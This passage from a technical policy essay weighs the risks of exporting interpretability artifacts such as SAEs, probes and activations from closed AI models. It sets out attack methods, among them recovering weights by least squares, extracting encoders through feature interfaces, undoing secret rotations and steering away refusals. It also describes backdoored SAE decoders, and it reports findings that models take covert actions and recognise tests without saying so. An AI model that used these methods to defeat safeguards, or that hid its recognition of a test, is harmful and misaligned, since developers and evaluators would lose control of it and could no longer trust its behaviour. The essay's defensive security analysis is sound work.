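$$x - \hat{x}_{\text{filtered}} = (x - \hat{x}_{\text{full}}) + f_j(x)\,d_j.$$

Anyone with the model can run it on texts about the missing topic and average the errors, which should point partly along $d_j$. They could also train a new dictionary on the same public conversations. Someone with a filtered dictionary for a closed model can do neither, because they have no activations $x$. The same filter would therefore protect a closed model better than Llama.

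Withholding labels has the same weakness. Goodfire provided its labels through its own service instead of including them with the file, but Neuronpedia later published automatically generated labels for the 70B dictionary.

McGrath and colleagues also argued that open SAEs for the leading open models of the time did not meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because the models didn't seem capable enough. This was reasonable in December 2024, but the argument depends on the model's capability and has to be made again for each stronger model. Goodfire has since published an SAE for DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model.

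### What people have done with them

Most published uses of these releases are in research. Borobia and colleagues' pruning tests and Shabalin and Piotrowski's neuron matching both used open suites, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used Gemma Scope 2 to examine how fine-tuning changes a model.

The Qwen Team tried more practical applications. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B produced Chinese text in 0.81% of responses that should have contained none. Penalising Chinese-language features during fine-tuning cut this to 0.22%. In another experiment, the team generated 4,000 safety-training examples targeting features that the existing data rarely activated. Training on these and 4,000 ordinary examples gave a safety score of 77.75%, compared with 71.75% for 8,000 ordinary examples.

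One of the team's failures is more relevant to misuse. The researchers first tried to steer models towards better answers during reinforcement learning, but steering couldn't reliably produce correct multi-step reasoning. They then amplified features linked to endless repetition. This easily made the models repeat themselves, and the researchers used the outputs as examples of what to avoid. The results suggest that a dictionary helps more with breaking a behaviour than with creating a skill, which is only partly reassuring because disabling refusals also means breaking a behaviour.

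Refusal features are already a standard demonstration. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) announced another suite, for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models, and used its features to push models towards refusing both harmful and harmless requests. McGrath says Goodfire and Haize Labs used feature steering to look for vulnerabilities in models.

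The papers and model cards for these suites report no misuse, but most were published at release, before anyone could have misused the files. Korznikov and colleagues found that apparently harmless directions can weaken safeguards, but this finding came from experiments, not from an incident.

### Why a clean record would prove little

Let $D$ be the claim that exporting similar artifacts would be dangerous for a closed model, and let $N$ be the absence of reported harm from the open suites. The absence of harm is evidence against $D$ only if it would be less likely when $D$ is true. For theft of parameters and attacks on safeguards,

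$$\frac{P(N \mid D)}{P(N \mid \text{not } D)} \approx 1.$$

Google offers Gemma's weights as a download, so nobody needs to reconstruct them from a transcoder. People with Llama's weights can weaken its refusals with simpler methods than a dictionary. Harm from the open suites would therefore be rare even if similar artifacts would badly expose a closed model.

Training data is a partial exception because Google and the Qwen Team published their models' weights but not the pretraining text. A dictionary that exposed private documents could therefore reveal something new, though an attacker looking for memorised text would probably start by querying the model.

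### The hidden-weights test

Researchers could extend the rebuilding experiment for transcoders to every kind of artifact. One group would hide an open model's weights, and another would try to recover them using only what a closed developer might export.

Because the weights are public, the custodian has to stop the team from using them, even by accident. One way is to have the team develop its method on the 270M and 1B Gemma 3 models, where it can freely compare weights and artifacts, then freeze its code and test it on the artifacts for the 4B and 12B models.

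A real attacker could practise in the same way before attacking a closed model. They could even train a network to predict weights from artifacts, using the five Gemma 3 models as training data. These models have 188 layers in total, each with known weights and several transcoders. The open suites may therefore make artifacts from closed models more dangerous, although nobody seems to have tried training such a network for an attack.

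| What the team receives | Closest existing result | What the test would add |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs for the residual stream | Some features roughly align with token embeddings | How well features match the output matrix and the neurons' output weights |
| Transcoders | In later layers, many features match neurons | Performance with MLPs rebuilt from transcoders alone |
| Transcoders from several random seeds | In some designs, most recurring features match neurons | Whether averaging matched features brings them closer to the weights |
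| Transcoders with a skip matrix | The matrix improves reconstruction | How much it improves the rebuilt MLPs |
| Crosscoders | None | Whether they reveal what the layers in between do |

The skip matrix and the crosscoder deserve special attention because they contain information that ordinary transcoders and SAEs lack. McDougall and colleagues trained some transcoders of the form

$$T(x) = W_{dec}f(x) + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\,x,$$

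where $W_{skip}$ is a full $d \times d$ matrix fitted to whatever part of the MLP behaves linearly. For Gemma 3 4B, it has about 6.6 million entries, compared with about 79 million weights in the MLP. Each entry combines the effects of thousands of neurons, so the holder can't simply read off any single neuron. But the matrix could still make a rebuilt layer more accurate, and the suite includes transcoders with and without it for comparison.

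A crosscoder is an SAE trained on several layers at once. Those in Gemma Scope 2 cover four layers, and each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and the later ones. A feature can therefore have a direction $d_i^{(1)}$ at one layer and a matching direction $d_i^{(2)}$ at a deeper one. Separately trained SAEs provide no such pairs. With enough of them, the holder could look for the matrix $M$ that minimises

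$$\sum_i \big\|M d_i^{(1)} - d_i^{(2)}\big\|^2.$$

This matrix would approximate the average effect of the layers in between. It wouldn't separate the weights of individual layers. The approximation might be poor, but the custodian could check it against real activations.

The test needs three measures of success, the first being how closely the rebuilt neurons match the originals. EleutherAI compares SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity. Pairing neurons the same way would stop the team from counting one rebuilt neuron as a match for several originals. The custodian could then report the share of neurons whose input and output weights both have a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the originals, after allowing for symmetries that don't change what the model computes.

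The second measure is how well the model works when the custodian installs the rebuilt parts. A control group should attempt the same task with artifacts from the wrong model. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B both have a hidden dimension of 4,096, so their residual-stream dictionaries could serve as controls for each other. If $L$ is the prediction loss of the resulting model, the leak is

$$G = L_{\text{wrong artifacts}} - L_{\text{right artifacts}}.$$

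Without this control, a team could get credit for what it achieved through general knowledge of transformers. The comparison should also include programming and mathematics, because a model's average loss can rise only slightly even when some of its abilities get much worse.

The third measure is how much computation and how many queries each group needs to reach a given level of performance. Both groups should have the same limits, and the custodian should record what each one uses. Artifacts that save 1% of the computation and queries needed to make a copy matter much less than artifacts that save 90%, even if the final copies are equally good.

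A successful recovery would show that weights can be recovered from that kind of artifact for that model. A failure would be weaker evidence, since a better method might succeed later. Developers could make failures more informative by offering a prize and letting many teams try.

### Reusing a dictionary after fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune one base model into several products, so an SAE trained on the base model may also work on the fine-tuned models. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024) tested this on the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. SAEs trained on the base models preserved the chat models' predictions about as well as SAEs trained on the chat models themselves. The base-model SAEs failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights more than usual.

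Lieberum and colleagues got a similar result with 1,024 responses from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. SAEs trained on the base model raised the prediction loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model, although they looked worse by unexplained variance. They suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly existing features fire and adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token.

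The last layer is a common exception. *Llama Scope* tested base SAEs from all 32 layers on about 4,000 chats and found no significant deterioration except at the final layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested six layers of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which doesn't have to write text from left to right. An SAE trained on the fine-tuned model was clearly better only at the deepest layer. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* concludes that whether an SAE can be reused depends on the model and the fine-tuning process. It also finds that some features may still fit when the SAE as a whole performs badly.

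The kind of change to the weights matters in pruning too. When Borobia and colleagues removed half of Gemma 3 1B's weights by size alone, Google's SAE left 7.7% of the variance unexplained, about three times as much as after Wanda pruning.

Prediction loss may make reuse look better than it is. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) inserted unmodified *Llama Scope* SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and gave it programming problems. The model solved 67.6% of them without an SAE and a median of 20.1% across layers with one. At the three layers where they also measured loss on web text, the SAEs avoided at least 96% of the increase in loss caused by wiping out the activations. The experiment didn't include an SAE trained on the chat model for comparison, so some of the decline in problems solved may come from inserting any SAE at all.

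The Qwen results show the opposite pattern. With base SAEs inserted, Qwen3 1.7B solved a median of 63.7% of the programming problems, even though the SAEs avoided only 22% to 77% of the damage on web text at the layers tested. This may be because the Qwen Team excluded extremely large activations, which often occur at the first token, from SAE training. The web-text test probably included these activations, while the programming test inserted the SAE only from the last prompt token onward.

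These findings matter to a company that publishes a base model and a dictionary for it, but not the weights of a chat model fine-tuned from it. Much of the dictionary will probably fit the chat model's middle layers, so the company has in effect exported a dictionary for both models. Someone with only text access to the chat model gains little. But if the company offers a steering service for that model, a user can submit thousands of directions from the dictionary, many of which other people may already have labelled.

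Someone with the closed model's activations could also test whether it came from the open base by checking how well the dictionary fits them. An unrelated model uses different coordinates, so a good fit would be strong evidence that it did. The dictionary would reveal less about what the company added in fine-tuning, because it was trained before those features existed. None of this applies directly to a closed model with a different size or separate pretraining.

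### Tampered SAEs

An artifact can also be used to tamper with a model's behavior. Ahlers and colleagues altered only the decoders of published SAEs, leaving the encoders and the language models unchanged. With the altered SAEs inserted, three open models added an unrequested but harmless line to the code they wrote. The attack's median success rate across layers was between 88% and 92% for each model. For any given activation, the same features fired as before, and several standard quality scores changed very little, so someone who checked only those would probably have missed the tampering. This was a laboratory demonstration, but it means anyone who runs an SAE or transcoder inside a model has to secure it as part of that model. A closed developer that accepts artifacts from outside researchers should verify where each file came from, confirm nobody has changed it, and test how the model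 behaves with it in place.

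## Which artifacts can be let out, and in what form?

A developer can usually release feature labels, numerical test results and probes that aren't used to guard the deployed model. It should usually keep dictionaries and large activation files in-house and let researchers query them there. Existing guidance rates kinds of access to a model but doesn't separately rate the artifacts made with that access, so the case for or against each form of release rests on derivations and on experiments with open models.

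### Ratings for access

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts and rated how much each kind of access to a closed model contributes to theft, safety bypass and other risks. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the ratings in May 2026 in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. One category, "Model Internals (Read)", covers activations, weights and architecture together. They rated it high for model theft and accidental exposure, and medium for safety bypass.

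A high rating means the attack would be much harder without this kind of access. That is true of weights, since anyone who copies them has the model, but much less true of activations from a single layer and hardly true at all of an 8 KB probe. Hurel and colleagues mention "interpretability data" once in that row, as something an intruder could use to manipulate the model's behaviour, but don't rate it separately. They describe all their ratings as indicative.

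The matrix also treats reading internals as something done within an agreed access period. It marks "access persistence", the risk that someone keeps their access after that period, as not applicable to reading. With an exported file, this is certain to happen, because the developer can't revoke the file.

Steering falls under a different row, which covers changes to activations, weights and safety controls. That row and ordinary text access are both rated high for safety bypass. By these ratings, letting an evaluator read activations poses less risk to the safeguards than letting a customer type prompts.

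Charnock and colleagues define three access levels. The lowest, AL1, lets evaluators query the model, including versions with fewer safeguards, and read its raw reasoning. AL2 adds fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities and the responses of safety classifiers. Only AL3 includes full access to activations, gradients and logits. The researchers wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. RUSI uses the same three levels but places selected activations at AL2.

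Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients make it easier to reverse engineer a model, but they don't say whether an evaluator may export a dictionary trained through a controlled interface.

### What evaluators want

Evaluators have good reasons to ask for more than a model's text output. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which removing the model's reasoning about being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. A model may also suspect a test without writing that it does. Anthropic's internal tools found signs of this in Mythos Preview in 6.5% of cases, but the model mentioned it in 0.8%.

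Apollo Research wants evaluators to receive intermediate activations by default whenever they can reasonably suspect that a model recognises tests or underperforms on purpose. If a developer steers its own model to reduce test awareness, Apollo wants outside evaluators to get an endpoint with the same steering. According to Apollo, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already counts activations, gradients and logits, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for a developer's in-house evaluators.

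None of these requests requires the developer to export a file. Apollo suggests that sensitive evaluations could take place in isolated environments. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any process on the model without copying its parameters. They could train probes, apply steering vectors and build dictionaries this way. A developer can therefore refuse most exports and still give evaluators what they ask for, as long as the evaluators can take their results out.

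### What embedded assessors may publish

In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but said it was currently unfeasible. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to it, and their agreements give some idea of which artifacts can leave the site.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's publications, but it can redact them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether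 METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

An earlier arrangement gave Anthropic stronger rights. It could have vetoed or redacted *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing. That review was based only on an internal report, so it probably contained fewer secrets. Evaluators with deeper access get better evidence but may be able to publish less of it.

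OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its own assessment. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and may ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted report. Transluce will also report publicly what access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined.

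Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by six people, who are allowed to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also asked outside assessors for time to fix problems before publication. Critics think the arrangements are too narrow. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) both compare them unfavourably with Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access.

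The agreement with Transluce is about a written report. The listed access includes raw reasoning, transcripts and internal evaluations, but not activations. "Non-public information" is broad enough to cover a probe's weights, a feature label or even the hidden dimension, so OpenAI could ask Transluce to remove any of these. Goodfire's main business is interpretability, so its work may more directly raise the question of exporting artifacts.

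### Labels, statistics and interfaces

If a developer exports only labels, the holder can't use them to steer the model or to set up equations for its weights. The labels still reveal topics, and outsiders can't tell whether the labels are right.

Aggregate statistics are usually safe to release if they are single numbers, such as an accuracy or a false alarm rate, but average vectors are riskier. If a paper's appendix gives the mean activations for honest and deceptive answers, anyone can subtract one from the other to get a steering vector.

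Averaged matrices can be even worse. The least-squares formula for recovering a weight matrix $M$ from inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$ uses the individual tokens only through two sums:

$$M = \Big(\sum_i y_i x_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

Dividing both sums by the number of tokens doesn't change the weight matrix that can be recovered from them. A researcher who exports the averages of $x_ix_i^\top$ and $y_ix_i^\top$ over ten million tokens has therefore exported the weight matrix, even though neither table contains any individual activation. For the first MLP matrix of a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 and 16,384 neurons, the two tables take up about 170 MB at 16 bits per number. Rounding these numbers could make the recovered matrix less accurate.

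A developer can also keep the dictionary in-house and run an interface that accepts text and returns the features that fire on it. Researchers can use it to test whether a label fits, look for cases where a feature fails, and compare the model's responses to pairs of prompts. The developer can log the queries, limit their number and close the service later. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* argues that AI companies will increasingly want interfaces that stay safe even if an adversary gets an employee's access, and that building them would make outside access cheaper too.

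What the interface returns matters a great deal. Suppose the dictionary has 65,536 features and the interface returns every feature's score before the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. For $N$ tokens, the scores form the matrix

$$S = W^{enc}X + b\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

whose rank is at most $d+1$, where $d$ is the hidden dimension and the columns of $X$ are the activations. As in the attack on logits by Carlini and colleagues, the singular values reveal $d$, and factoring $S$ gives the encoder and the activations up to an unknown linear mixing. That mixing would hardly matter to someone who wanted to train a student or fit a map to another model.

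This calculation fails if the interface returns only the features that fire, perhaps 100 per token, because each new token then adds 4,096 unknown activation entries and only 100 equations. That failure doesn't prove the interface is safe, because the features that don't fire also narrow the possibilities, and a user could combine many responses with assumptions about how the dictionary reconstructs activations. A developer can make such attacks harder by returning only the strongest few features and rounding their values.

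### Smaller and coarser files

Leaving out layers is a good precaution because it can withhold the inputs or outputs that least squares needs to recover a matrix, but it only works if no other export supplies them. If one researcher exports final states this year and another exports logits for the same texts next year, anyone with both files can recover the output matrix from about 4,096 tokens. A developer therefore needs a register of the layer, texts and recipient for every export.

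Leaving features out of a dictionary limits what its holder can look up or steer with, as long as the developer removes those features' directions as well as their labels.

Lower precision protects less than it may seem to. Suppose a developer stores a matrix's outputs at 4 bits per number, using 16 levels spread over four standard deviations on either side of the mean. The rounding error is then about 14% of a standard deviation. If the inputs are exact and vary equally in all directions, and the rounding errors behave like independent noise, the recovered matrix has a relative error of about

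$$0.14\sqrt{\frac{n}{N}},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $N$ the number of tokens. With 4,096 inputs and ten million tokens, this is 0.3%. Real activations vary much less evenly, so the error would be larger in some directions. Rounding the inputs as well would add a bias that more data doesn't remove.

Rounding protects a single vector even less. If the entries of a steering vector roughly follow a bell curve, keeping only their signs shrinks the vector from 8 KB to 512 bytes but leaves a cosine of about $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ with the original, so it still points in much the same direction.

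Developers can also restrict who receives a file. RUSI suggests controls such as vetting, a duty to destroy data after the project and environments that block exports. METR (2026) sorts its own confidential information into six levels and limits details of non-public models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. These measures lower the chance of a leak but can't reverse one. Hurel and colleagues cite LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved researchers in 2023 and which then appeared in full on BitTorrent.

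### Rotating the coordinates

A developer could keep a secret random rotation $R$ and export $Rv$ in place of every vector $v$. Take two dimensions, the vectors $u=(4,3)$ and $v=(3,4)$, and a quarter turn that sends $(a,b)$ to $(-b,a)$. Then

$$Ru=(-3,4), \qquad Rv=(-4,3), \qquad Ru\cdot Rv = 24 = u\cdot v.$$

All four vectors have length 5, so the cosine between the two features is 0.96 before and after the rotation. But $v\cdot Rv = 0$, so the exported vector is perpendicular to the one the model uses.

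The same happens in 4,096 dimensions. A random rotation leaves every similarity between features unchanged, but the cosine between a vector and its rotated version is usually within 0.03 of zero. If the holder submits the rotated vector to a steering service, it works about as well as a random direction. (Random directions can also weaken safeguards, as Korznikov and colleagues found, so the service still needs its own checks.)

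Files rotated with the same $R$ also work together. A rotated probe gives the same scores on rotated activations, because $(Rw)\cdot(Rh)=w\cdot h$, and the same features fire in a rotated dictionary. A researcher can study clusters of features, train new probes and measure reconstruction error without seeing the developer's coordinates. They can't use the model's real output matrix to see which tokens a feature makes more likely, or test a feature's effect unless the developer rotates the feature back.

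A rotation doesn't stop the least-squares attack described earlier, so the file still contains information about the weights up to symmetry. It also doesn't hide the hidden dimension or stop anyone from using the activations as a training signal. A linear map fitted between the rotated activations and an open model's activations absorbs $R$, so the holder can still transfer a probe or steering vector from the closed model to the open one. Vectors transferred from the open model to the closed one come out rotated, so they are no use in the real model.

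Publishing similarities instead of vectors gives the same protection and no more. A table $G$ of dot products between all the features in a dictionary $D$ satisfies

$$G = D^\top D = (RD)^\top(RD).$$

The full table of feature similarities, $G$, can be factored to recover the whole dictionary up to a rotation or reflection, so it reveals as much as a rotated dictionary. A table for a few dozen features reveals only how those features relate.

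The secret rotation $R$ can also be recovered by someone who obtains ordinary activations $H$ for the same tokens as a rotated file $B=RH$, perhaps through an interface. With about 4,096 independent tokens, they can compute the singular value decomposition $BH^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$ and recover $R = UV^\top$. Even activations from different texts of the same kind would help, because the directions of greatest variance should correspond. Once they have $R$, they can undo the rotation in every file exported with it. Rotation is most useful where no interface returns raw activations. Using a different rotation for each recipient would also help the developer trace a leaked file.

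### Deciding one request

Suppose a researcher has spent two months at a company studying a closed model with a hidden dimension of 4,096. The company sells text access to the model, runs a steering service that returns only text, and publishes a smaller open-weight model from the same family. The researcher asks to export three files from one middle layer: a deception probe, an SAE with 65,536 features, and activations for ten million tokens with their source texts. Half the texts are public web pages, and the rest are internal transcripts of the model reasoning through tasks. The deployed model has no monitor based on the probe.

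Under RUSI's matrix, all three files would come under the row with a high rating for theft. Judging them separately gives a different picture.

| Harm | Probe (8 KB) | SAE (1.1 GB) | Activations (82 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering parameters | Reveals only the hidden dimension | No known method, but little testing | No matrix from one layer alone; more if the holder has a neighbouring layer |
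| Training a copy | Negligible | Probably very little | Small at this size; the reasoning text may help more |
| Attacking the deployed model | Low, because it guards nothing | Thousands of directions for the steering service | Directions for any behaviour the texts show clearly |
| Disclosure | Low if the training examples are public | Topics, and any private example texts | The transcripts, even if the developer removes the text and the weights later leak |

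The company can release the probe, which isn't used as a safeguard and would probably be a weak one. It should first check that the training examples contain nothing private and that it doesn't plan to build a monitor from the same data and layer. If the probe did guard the deployed model, the company should keep the probe's weights and detailed scores private, since an attacker could train a text classifier to imitate the scores and use it to find inputs the probe wouldn't flag. In either case, refusing to release the probe would do little harm to research, because another group with access could rebuild it from a published recipe and dataset.

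The SAE is the hardest of the three to judge. Releasing it in its original coordinates is risky because a user could submit any of its directions to the steering service. A rotated copy would mostly remove that risk and preserve the geometry for research, but nobody has measured how much an SAE reveals about the weights up to symmetry. For now, the company should keep the SAE private, publish labels with public example texts, and offer an interface that returns the strongest features. It could release a rotated copy if a hidden-weights test on an open model, such as the closed model's sibling, shows little leakage.

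This refusal prevents outsiders from searching the whole dictionary or studying how all its features relate. The company can partly make up for this by running the researcher's code internally, including comparisons with random baselines, and exporting the scores.

The activations should stay inside too, mainly because they would help attackers. The file's ten million tokens are over 2,000 times what someone would need to fit a plain linear map from the open sibling to the closed model. With that map, they could translate directions they found in the sibling and submit them to the steering service. A smaller sample wouldn't reliably prevent this, since researchers have fitted maps and made refusal directions with far less data. Rotating the activations would block this route, but the internal transcripts still wouldn't be public. Copying is less of a worry, because the file has only a tenth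 as many tokens as the smallest distillation run described earlier.

Most of what the researcher needs is much smaller than 82 GB. Showing how well the probe works takes one score per token, or about 20 MB for all ten million. The company can let the researcher publish the scores for the public texts alongside those texts, but only summary results for the transcripts. If the researcher needs whole vectors to test a new method, the company could provide a rotated file made from the public pages, as long as no interface returns raw activations for that layer and the register lists no matching export from a neighbouring one.

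A researcher who leaves without the full file can't use the data to answer new questions later, and other groups can't check the analysis independently. The company could keep the file in its secure environment for a fixed period, say two years, and let the researcher or an approved critic run further tests there. The loss for dictionary training is smaller than it looks, since even the small Gemma SAEs used 4 billion tokens.

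The researcher should also be free to publish what they asked for, what the company refused and which conclusions depend on the withheld files. METR and Transluce have negotiated similar rights for their reports. Readers can then give less weight to a claim about deception that rests on activations nobody outside the company can inspect, even if the company had good reasons to keep them private.
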